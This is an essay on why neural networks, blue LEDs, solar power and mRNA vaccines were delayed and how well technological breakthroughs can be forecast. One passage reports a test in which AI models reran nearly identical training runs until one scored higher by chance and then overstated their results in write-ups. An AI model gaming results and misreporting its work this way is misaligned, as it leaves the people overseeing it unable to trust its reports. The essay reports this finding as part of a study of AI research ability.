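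The mRNA flu vaccine was up to 27 percent more effective than existing shots in a trial of more than 40,000 people over 50, according to *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine* (Park, 2026). But by the time it was approved, federal agencies had stopped recommending flu vaccines for many people. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) adds that the timing of strain selection could limit the benefit. Health authorities choose each season's flu strains months ahead because older vaccines take that long to make, so making vaccines faster with mRNA helps less unless the authorities choose later.

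The most promising new use is treating cancer. Moderna and Merck's vaccine, intismeran, contains instructions for up to 34 abnormal proteins found in a patient's tumor, and is meant to make the immune system attack any cancer cells that remain after surgery. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) describes a trial of 1,137 people who had undergone surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. All received the standard drug, Keytruda, and two thirds also received the vaccine. After two years, 82.2 percent of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0 percent of those given Keytruda alone. That is one fewer recurrence or death for about every eight people vaccinated.

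The groups did about equally well for the first six months, which fits the idea that the immune response takes time to build. The trial has not run long enough to show whether vaccinated patients live longer. Each vaccine takes about six weeks to prepare, and the companies have not announced a price, according to ABC News' *A novel mRNA cancer vaccine helps reduce the chances* (2026).

Some analysts doubt that intismeran will sell well even if regulators approve it. MarketWatch's *Moderna's cancer vaccine is 'likely' to get approved* (2026) quotes one who argues that giving drugs such as Keytruda before surgery works about as well and may cost much less. The oncologist Daniel Olson replies that many patients in the trial could not have had that treatment, because doctors learned how advanced their cancer was only after operating. In an earlier, smaller trial, the vaccine group's risk of recurrence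 or death was still about half that of the comparison group after five years, which offers some support for a lasting benefit. Moderna and Merck are running nine mid- and late-stage trials of intismeran, including three late-stage trials in lung cancer.

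## Missing parts or neglect: what caused the delays

A technology can be delayed because it lacks a part that nobody knows how to make, or because too few people work on it and they have too little money. More funding should quickly end a delay caused by neglect, but may achieve little while a part is missing. Both problems delayed all four technologies, in different proportions.

| | Bottleneck | What removed it | Did the solution come from outside the field? | Evidence of neglect |
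|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Computing power and labeled images | Graphics chips and ImageNet | Almost entirely | Few people noticed the early versions of backpropagation |
| LED lighting | Good gallium nitride crystals with a p-type layer | A buffer layer, and heating to drive out hydrogen | Very little of it | About 5 people attended sessions on gallium nitride in 1992, and 500 attended those on its rival |
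| Solar power | Cost | Better cells, cheaper silicon, larger factories | Partly | The United States cut its solar program by 90 percent after 1981 |
| mRNA vaccines | Inflammation, and getting mRNA into cells | Modified letters and lipid nanoparticles | Partly, since companies developed the particles for other drugs | Funders repeatedly rejected Karikó's applications |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Funders in every field reject most proposals, including many that deserve rejection, so a rejected application doesn't show that the money would have helped. How progress changed when funding arrived or was withdrawn is more useful evidence, but only solar power has good figures on this.

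### Crawford's two gates

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has a test for whether a delay needs explaining. In his blog essay *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, he argues that an invention must be technically possible and must have a market, which means that somebody can make it at a price that others will pay. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, for example, but Crawford thinks it had no market and so changed little.

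Crawford measures an invention's delay only from the point when a practical version was possible and people would have bought it. He counts early light bulbs, which burned out too quickly, and early threshing machines, which kept breaking down, as prototypes. Even once a practical version is possible, somebody has to have the idea, get free of other work, find money and work through the failures, so he considers a wait of many years normal for a recent invention and several decades normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

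Missing parts can be easy to overlook. Crawford used to wonder why navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the military need was obvious. He then learned that ships first needed telescopes, because nobody could make out the flags at a distance without them.

The four technologies were delayed for different reasons. Blue LEDs had a market by 1968, when RCA wanted them for televisions, but nobody knew how to make a good one. Solar cells worked in 1954 but cost too much for anyone who had a cheaper source of power. Neural networks were used commercially to read bank checks in the 1990s but were not yet good enough to handle ordinary photographs. mRNA vaccines had no approved delivery system until 2018 and no large market until 2020.

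Crawford cannot immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain, but this is partly a result of his definitions. A bright blue LED became practical only through Nakamura's work, and Nichia sold it almost at once. Crawford's definitions therefore count hardly any delay and leave out the years in which almost nobody studied gallium nitride. People make an invention technically feasible by working on it, so neglect can delay feasibility itself. The model explains well why an invention did not come centuries earlier, but it is much less useful for judging whether more effort would have saved fifteen years.

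### Potter's survey of 166 inventions

In 2026 the writer Brian Potter tried to measure how long inventions are usually delayed. He asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, whether each of 166 inventions could have come earlier, and compared the date it appeared with the date by which it would have been "straightforward" to make. About 90 percent appeared within 50 years of that date. Longer delays were more common in medicine.

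Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* illustrates the method with the airplane. Powered flight needs an engine that is powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, only about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have. The simplest stethoscope is a tube, and chemists had known about ether for about three centuries before surgeons adopted it in the 1840s, so missing parts don't explain the delay in either case.

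Marginal Revolution finds it reassuring that 90 percent of useful technologies arrive within fifty years of becoming possible. That is fair compared with a wait of centuries, but fifty years is too generous a limit for ruling out neglect, which could delay a technology by thirty years without pushing it past the limit. By most of the starting dates used earlier, the delays for neural networks, LEDs and mRNA vaccines would all be under fifty years, and solar power would exceed that by only a decade or so.

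The dates are also estimates by an AI model, Claude, which learned from histories written by people who knew the outcome. Such histories tend to present whatever came just before an invention as what made it possible. Potter published the full prompt and the output for each invention, so historians can check individual dates, but no list of correct answers exists to score them against. His sample also consists of inventions that succeeded, which could bias the results.

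Potter measures delay from when an invention became feasible, while Crawford measures it from when someone could have sold it, which can be later. The same invention can therefore show a long delay by Potter's measure and none by Crawford's.

### Could solar power have come sooner?

Nemet makes the strongest case that money would have shortened a delay. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, he dates cheap solar power to about 2018, when solar plants began to win contracts against fossil fuels without subsidies. He counts three periods when governments did little with the technology: fifteen years before the 1973 oil crisis, fifteen between the American cuts of 1981 and Japan's rooftop program, and about five after the 2008 financial crisis. These total about 35 years, more than half the history of commercial solar cells. Nemet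 doubts that steady support could have recovered all that time, but thinks half is realistic. Cheap solar power would then have arrived around 2002, just as China's economy began to grow faster, and much of that growth might have run on solar power instead of coal.

Figures in Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* (2024) give this some support. The annual rates below are calculated from its totals.

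| Period | Total fall in panel prices | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1981, with large US programs | 80% | 21% |
| 1981–2001, mostly without them | 79% | 7.5% |
| 2001–2021, with German and Chinese support | 96% | 15% |

During the first period, the US government ran a "Block Buy" program, in which it bought panels from manufacturers on condition that each round was cheaper and more efficient than the last. The program ended in 1985. Nemet says engineers had essentially invented the modern panel by then and mostly just needed to make it in much larger numbers.

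The slow years also fit Wright's law. Capacity grew more than 100-fold between 1981 and 2001, which means the price fell by about 21 percent with each doubling, close to the usual rate. Prices seem to have fallen slowly because production doubled slowly.

Europe had a similar chance. In 1983 Wolfgang Palz, who ran the European Commission's solar research, asked for 400 to 750 million European Currency Units (roughly equal to euros) for factories, and at least 500 million more to subsidize buyers. The Commission kept spending tens of millions a year. Palz remembers that most officials expected future energy to come from nuclear power.

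Nemet's estimate is a judgment he offered in conversation, and there are several reasons to doubt it. It assumes that production lowers costs, which the price record alone cannot prove. Some savings depended on advances in other industries, although Kavlak and colleagues put all such contributions at less than a quarter of the total. A crash program in 1985 might also have caused a shortage of purified silicon like the one that raised panel prices in the mid-2000s. Even so, a loss of ten years or more seems likely.

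Neglect is a weaker explanation for LEDs, since several large companies spent money on gallium nitride and gave up around 1974 because they could not make it work. But the solutions came partly from laboratory accidents, which happen more often when more people run experiments. Other semiconductor researchers had been using buffer layers since the 1960s, so a larger field would probably have tried one on gallium nitride before 1986.

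Pandemic funding clearly shortened the last stage of mRNA vaccine development, compressing years of trials into months. It is harder to say how much extra money could have helped in the 1990s. Researchers had to discover the immune reaction to mRNA before they could prevent it, though a better-funded field might have noticed the reaction sooner.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks lacked hardware that other people were developing for other purposes. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that this is common in computer science. An idea can win because it suits the available machines and software rather than because it is better than its rivals, and an idea that loses for this reason can look bad for decades. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered its main principles a century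 later, when they had vacuum tubes developed for radio and radar.

By the early 1980s, neural network researchers were arguing that they needed machines that could do many calculations in parallel. Companies and universities built some, but many were designed for logic programs, the specialty of the rival symbolic approach. The best known, the Connection Machine of 1985, came from a company that went bankrupt after its military funding ran out. Chips made for neural networks in the 1990s were promising but did not last, because each new version was expensive and there were no consumer sales to fund it. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that a specialized chip could be out of date within a few years. Even in 2020, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop.

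Software had a similar effect. AI students were expected to know LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker suggests this is partly why symbolic AI stayed popular.

A large national project could have afforded enough hardware in 1995 to match the two graphics cards used for AlexNet in 2012. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 360-fold between those years, so matching the cards would have taken around 700 specialized 1995 chips. Those chips also ran several times slower, which raises this very rough estimate into the thousands. The project would still have lacked the photographs needed for training, because few people had digital cameras in 1995 and the web was tiny. It would also have needed someone willing to fund it before there was any proof that larger networks would work.

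Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes the same problem in more recent work. He finds that some old papers had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but not enough data or computing power to make it work. A reader of *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* argued similarly that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because the parts of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them.

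The hardware lottery falls somewhere between a missing part and neglect. The chips that neural networks needed did not exist, mostly because nobody with money wanted them. More money in the 1990s might have saved some years, though probably not decades.

### Why the cause matters to a forecaster

Forecasters can track a missing part if it is measurable. The price of computing power, for example, falls fairly regularly, so anyone who knows how much a method needs can estimate when it will become affordable. Neglect follows no such trend. It can end whenever a stubborn founder funds research on an unpopular crystal or a virus creates a sudden need for a vaccine, or it can last indefinitely.

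In practice, the distinction between missing parts and neglect is less clear. Pankove knew in 1973 which two parts the blue LED lacked, but not when anyone would make them. Dean's estimate that neural networks needed a million times more computing power came after they had succeeded. A forecaster who believes that AI needs only more computing power can extrapolate from past trends, but one who believes that it needs a different method has to guess when somebody will find it, or whether somebody already has and is being ignored.

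### Rivals to today's AI

Timothy Lee, writing in Understanding AI, takes the second possibility seriously. Leading companies learned from AlexNet that larger models trained on more data work better. Lee thinks they could equally have learned to distrust conventional wisdom, and he warns against letting the lessons of AlexNet "harden into dogma". In 2024 he saw at least a chance that gains from scaling would slow or stop within a few years, in which case the field would need a new generation of nonconformists.

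Two years later there is little sign of that. But the hardware lottery gives another reason to worry, since companies now design chips for today's neural networks. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix known weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as trouble recognizing rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips commonly used for AI. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited hardware. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) accepts that hardware speeds up the ideas that fit it, but worries that specialized chips may narrow the field too early.

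LeCun, who was himself on the neglected side in the 1990s, is one of the best-funded dissenters. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He considers language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), and wants to build world models, which predict what will happen in the physical world and how an action would change it. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report on a talk he gave in Seoul in October. That is a large concession, because much of the recent progress has been in those subjects.

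LeCun prefers a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns each of two related inputs, such as two captions for the same photograph, into a list of numbers and learns to make the lists agree, instead of predicting the next word. A second part of the training prevents it from giving every input the same list, which would make the lists agree whatever the inputs were.

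Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested whether text models and image models represent the same things as similar. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbors in each model and measured the overlap.

| Text model | Weights | Training text (tokens, or word pieces) | Overlap with an image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 116 billion | 18.4% |
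| Qwen2.5, the best language model tested | 72 billion | about 18 trillion | 15.4% |

On the same data, the JEPA also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-word prediction to reach a given level of agreement. The test measures how a model organizes information, so it does not show that the JEPA can write a program or plan a route. The JEPA also trained on text that accompanies images on the web, which suits a test about images. The paper's proofs do not cover the type of JEPA used as a world model, which has to learn to predict one list from the other. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current world models are brittle.

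Other rivals change much less. A transformer uses attention, which gives it access to every earlier word in a passage. A recurrent network keeps a summary that it updates with each word, which takes less memory but can lose details. Hybrid models combine the two. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) tested a transformer and a hybrid from the same family, each with about 7 billion weights. The hybrid predicted text better overall, but the transformer was competitive when the answer depended on repeating something from earlier in the passage.

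*Flash PD-SSM* (2026) reports a similar advantage in much smaller models. With 100 million weights, a hybrid averaged 40.9 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 39.3 percent for a transformer. With 230 million weights, the hybrid averaged 44.0 percent and the transformer 43.7 percent. The gap had almost closed, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A company could adopt a hybrid while keeping its data and most of its training methods, and users might not notice the change.

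Diffusion language models differ more from standard models, which write one word after another. They start with a scrambled or partly hidden text and improve it over several passes. They get better with more data and larger networks, but *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers understand their scaling less well than that of standard models. This makes it risky for a company to commit a very large training run to one.

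### Would the large laboratories find it first?

One reply to Lee is that neglect is less likely now, because large laboratories can afford to try many ideas and have AI to help them. There is good evidence that AI speeds up their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI assistance (summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

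The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

However, researchers can work faster without exploring more approaches. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. AI laboratories publish little about how much they spend on alternatives to their main approach.

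In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested more directly whether AI can find new methods. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new way to improve a language model after its main training, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

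GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and strong the results were. Two later models did not fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included a description of it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

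This was a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. But other tests had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous research projects with 18 models, and none produced a fundamentally new method. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents handled the engineering in two case studies but did not produce original research at the level of a leading conference.

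For now, AI seems to strengthen the dominant approach more than it helps anyone look for a replacement. That makes it more likely that researchers are overlooking a good idea, but also harder for that idea to displace the dominant approach. In 2012 the leading vision methods had almost stopped improving, and a university group could beat them with two gaming graphics cards. A new approach today has to catch up with systems that are improving quickly and cost far more to train. If it shows a clear advantage at small scale, the large laboratories can copy it, much as vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. An outsider could well supply the next important idea, but one of today's leading companies would probably be the first to use it at full scale.

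## Which of the breakthroughs could have been forecast

Of the four technologies, only solar power had a takeoff that a forecaster could have dated from a price trend, and even that date could have been off by most of a decade in either direction. LED lighting became predictable only after somebody had made a bright blue LED. The cost of computing fell steadily for decades before neural networks succeeded, but nobody knew how much computing the networks needed. Forecasters had no useful trend to extend for mRNA vaccines.

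### Forecasting costs from past costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far simple trend forecasts usually miss. They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average change per year (the drift), and *n* is a random shock. Because *y* is a logarithm, a constant *μ* means a constant percentage change each year. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels, the next forecast starts from the higher price, not from the old trend.

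Farmer and Lafond tested the method by pretending to be in the past. They took six years of data on a technology, calculated the average yearly change, extended it up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with what happened. Then they moved the starting date forward a year and did it again. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be:

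average of (error/*K*)² = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *m* is the number of past yearly changes used, and *τ* is the number of years ahead. The first *τ* comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows the further ahead the forecast looks and shrinks with more data. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate *K* as well. With five past changes, a forecast ten years ahead typically misses by about 7.7 times *K*. With thirty, it misses by about half as much.

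The actual squared errors were roughly twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year, and chose the size of the carry-over to match the observed errors. That makes the good fit less impressive than it looks, although a single carry-over value worked for all the technologies at nearly every forecast length. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

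A more serious limitation is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. So their results apply to technologies that are already known to keep getting cheaper.

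### How wide the solar forecast was

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when a panel cost 82 cents per watt and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Their equations give a median forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.20. The forecast was informative even though the top of that range is sixty times the bottom, because it left only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

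Solar panel prices have so far fallen faster than the median forecast. By late 2024, Chinese panels sold for roughly 10 cents per watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, while the median forecast for 2024 was about 27 cents. The actual price was near the low end of the forecast's 95 percent range but inside it.

The same method can estimate when one technology will undercut another. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and never got cheaper. They found even odds that solar would be cheaper by about 2024. But a typical error in a solar price forecast that far ahead equals almost eight years of average progress, so a forecaster could be nearly certain that solar would become cheaper and still be badly wrong about the year.

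Extrapolating a price trend is even less reliable when the record is short. Solar panel prices fell by about 21 percent a year from 1974 to 1981. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected panels in 2001 to cost less than 1 percent of their 1981 price, but they cost 21 percent of it. A forecaster in 2001 who extended the slower decline of the previous twenty years would have predicted a 2021 price about five times too high. In both cases the trend broke when government support changed, which no one could have predicted from the price record.

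### Whether production data help

Wright's law relates costs to cumulative production instead of time, so one might expect it to forecast better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) runs the same kind of test on 51 of the technologies. In its version of the law, the change in the logarithm of cost each year is a fixed multiple of the change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock.

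They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly, yet it did only slightly better than the time trend. Production of most of these goods grew at a fairly steady rate, and adding it up over the years smooths out the fluctuations, so knowing cumulative production added little to knowing the date. For solar panels, the two methods predicted nearly identical declines of about 12 percent a year in logarithmic terms.

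Wright's law is more useful for estimating how costs would change if a government doubled production, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data come from published studies of experience curves, so the sample probably favors technologies that fit the law.

Forecasts for new technologies depend more on the forecaster's judgment. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, found that forecasts with the same learning rate can differ materially depending on assumptions such as whether manufacturers in one region learn from production in another.

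### How expert forecasts compare

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from past surveys, and the model forecasts were made from past dates using Wright's law or a time trend. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer.

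Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, they found that the experts' ranges also tended to be narrower, so experts seem to be overconfident as well as too cautious. One of the researchers notes in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and a group of related technologies. The six energy technologies benefited from the same climate policies, so their results are not fully independent.

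Experts may have a social reason for caution. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though this had happened with solar power. But experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite several decades of forecasts that put American nuclear costs too low by about a factor of three. In both cases the experts seem to have given the past trend too little weight.

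The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has the best-known record of underestimating solar power. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, its main scenarios showed annual additions of solar capacity staying roughly flat, while actual additions kept rising. The IEA says these scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of any one edition, but policies kept changing in the same direction, and the next edition usually left out the next change too. A 2022 study, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, argues that energy models in general have overestimated the cost of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast they would spread. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

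Extending a trend in production can go wrong in the other direction. Around 2014, an IEA scenario meant to be favorable to renewables had solar panels supplying 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond remarked that extending solar's past growth would give it 20 percent of all energy use by 2027, but they warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Solar power reached about 10 percent of electricity in the first half of 2026, and electricity is only a fraction of energy use, so the extrapolation was far too high. At the recent pace, though, solar will pass the IEA's figure around 2030, twenty years early.

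Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. This fits Nemet's view that solar benefited from being modular. However, experts who rated solar panels in the 2020s already knew how cheap they had become, which may have influenced their ratings.

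### Haitz's law and the blue LED

Around 2000, LED researcher Roland Haitz pointed out a pattern going back to the late 1960s. Under Haitz's law, the cost of a given amount of LED light falls by a factor of ten every decade, while the light from a single LED package rises by a factor of about twenty.

Haitz also thought that white LEDs could reach 200 lumens per watt by 2020 if enough money went into research. They gave well over 200 by 2021, so this forecast, made twenty years ahead, was very good. Efficiency cannot keep rising, because an LED cannot give off more energy than it takes in. Haitz's law has no such built-in limit, since manufacturers can make packages larger and cheaper, but for the same reason it is more a summary of what the industry has managed so far than a fact of physics.

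Haitz's law would have been much less help before 1993. Someone who plotted the same data in 1985 would have correctly expected brighter and cheaper red lamps. But household lighting needed blue LEDs, and the red trend couldn't be used to predict when anyone would make good gallium nitride. Once Nakamura had a working design, the output of his blue LEDs rose about 120-fold in four years, when at Haitz's rate it would have roughly tripled.

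By 2000 the bottleneck was gone, and the remaining improvement was gradual, of the kind that trends describe well. Adoption was still hard to predict, as the Department of Energy's low projection for 2020 suggests.

### What AI researchers expected in 1970

Neural networks also depended on computing power, which followed a well-known trend. AI researchers could have used Moore's law from 1965, but most of them did not think computing power mattered much. According to Gwern's essay *Timing Technology*, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1970 that most of his colleagues, polled the year before, expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years. Michie added that there was fair agreement that "the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations." Gwern replies that the computers of the time fell short by at least a factor of a million.

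AI researchers around 1970 had some reason to think that hardware was not the main obstacle. They had no good way to train a network with several layers, so a computer a million times faster would not have given them AlexNet. They saw the problem as one of representing knowledge. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* said that the most important problems in AI centered on using many different kinds of knowledge in one system. It also included research on parallel computers, so MIT was not ignoring hardware, but it had no way to know how much hardware would matter.

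A forecaster in 1970 who knew about the million-fold gap could have predicted a date of 2010, because closing it takes about twenty doublings, or forty years at one doubling every two years. That is close to 2012, but partly by luck. Dean's million-fold estimate starts from 1990, and the same calculation then gives 2030. The trend was reliable enough, but estimates of how much computing was needed varied enormously even after the fact. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, tried to solve this problem by using the brain as the target. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) forecast that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s.

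Opinion polls were little help in predicting dates. A range of 10 to 100 years from 1969 runs from 1979 to 2069, so it was very unlikely to be wrong but not much use for planning. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, the answers split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Those who answered 20 years were clearly wrong, since that meant 1992. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, presented the results as samples of subjective opinion and wrote that prediction lacked an objective basis.

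### Why mRNA had no trend to follow

Several things related to mRNA vaccines did improve steadily. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year from 2001, and fast sequencing let vaccine makers get the coronavirus's genetic code within weeks of the outbreak. But the main obstacles to mRNA vaccines were inflammation and delivery, not sequencing, and researchers overcame them through a few discoveries years apart. Nobody seems to have kept a long record of a measure such as protein produced per dose, which might have shown the field getting closer to a working vaccine.

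In 2018 a well-informed observer could have forecast that an mRNA vaccine would probably work one day, because the main components already existed. The date depended on a pandemic. Four flu pandemics occurred between 1918 and 2009, which suggests a chance of roughly 4 percent a year, so the observer would most likely have forecast no pandemic and no vaccine for 2020.

### Knowing what without knowing when

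Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee correctly that something is possible and that others will want it, but rarely get the date right. His main example is a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the MIT Media Lab, whose members expected fast home internet connections and pocket computers. They were right about nearly everything except timing, and hardly any of the people in the book became rich as a result. An analyst quoted in the essay expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" until they suddenly did.

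When an early product fails, people can wrongly conclude that nobody wants it. Videophones flopped after the 1964 World's Fair because they were not good enough, but people blamed callers' reluctance to be seen. Half a century later, Gwern watched his aunt make video calls on her phone.

Asking the people who work on a technology may not help, because few will publish a paper concluding that their field should wait twenty years. Even afterward, they may disagree about what caused the delay. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, blames the cost of screens, sensors and batteries, which fell only when manufacturers made them for smartphones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that somebody could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. A forecaster could have followed component prices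 if Lanier is right, but would have had nothing to follow if Luckey is.

Gwern's claim about timing fits all four technologies, especially the blue LED. Gwern's other claim, that people are good at foreseeing what will happen, is weaker because the essay draws mostly on predictions that came true. A fair test would also count the ones that did not. Virtual reality remains a minor product compared with the smartphone.

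Gwern suggests that investors return to a promising idea after each failure but wait longer each time, perhaps 2.5 years, then 5, 10 and 20, or try again whenever computing becomes ten times cheaper. This limits the cost of a bad idea and ensures that somebody eventually tries a good one under better conditions, without anyone having to forecast when it will work.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

A forecaster with no trend to extrapolate might look for signs that a breakthrough is near. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) proposes four patterns, based on Korzekwa's work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He presents them as impressions he has not tested statistically, and thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

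The first pattern is that early versions are nearly useless. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a few sentences and failed after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. Builders who only want to show that something works can ignore everything else. Korzekwa's main exception is the atomic bomb, whose makers had to produce a usable weapon at once because they were at war and had very little material. The pattern fits LEDs and neural networks well. It fits mRNA only if the 1990 mouse experiment counts as the first version, since the first mRNA vaccines on the market were about 95 percent effective.

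The second pattern is that improvement speeds up after the breakthrough. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for over fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. Improvement in blue LEDs sped up in a similar way. Korzekwa gives computer hardware as a counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology. Solar panels don't fit the pattern either, since their price fell more slowly after 1981.

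Antibiotics show how a burst of progress can end. After penicillin proved effective in the 1940s, researchers found most of the major classes of antibiotic within about 25 years, largely by testing microbes from soil. Then they kept rediscovering the same substances, bacteria became resistant to the drugs in use, and many companies left the field because new antibiotics earned little. Very few new classes have reached patients since. The first two decades match Korzekwa's pattern, so a forecaster in 1960 would have had good reason to expect rapid discovery to continue.

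Korzekwa's third pattern is that smaller advances come shortly before a famous breakthrough. Sulfa drugs treated infections before penicillin did, and very bright flash lamps preceded the laser. He considers this pattern less robust and suggests it may only reflect how fast technology in general was improving between 1700 and 2000. Akasaki and Amano's work of 1986 and 1989 provided such precursors to the blue LED. But the ImageNet contest results barely improved between 2010 and 2011, so they would have misled an observer who checked them just before the breakthrough.

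The last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until the breakthrough happens. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and doubts about penicillin helped delay it by ten years. Nearly all experts wrongly doubted gallium nitride. Expert doubt is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a technology, but it is an equally poor reason to expect a breakthrough. Korzekwa's examples are all technologies that worked, and experts also disagree about ideas that never do.

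## Technologies that stalled and never became dominant

Many technologies had a working demonstration, expert support and plenty of money, but never became dominant. Energy scholar Vaclav Smil's 2023 book *Invention and Innovation: A Brief History of Hype and Failure* examines some of them and sorts failed inventions into three groups.

Some inventions succeeded and then turned out to be harmful. Smil's examples include leaded gasoline and, according to Publishers Weekly's *Invention and Innovation*, the pesticide DDT. Others seemed certain to dominate and never did. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Rao's review of Smil's book, lists airships, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. People are still waiting for a third group, which includes travel through vacuum tubes, an idea more than two centuries old that Elon Musk revived as the Hyperloop.

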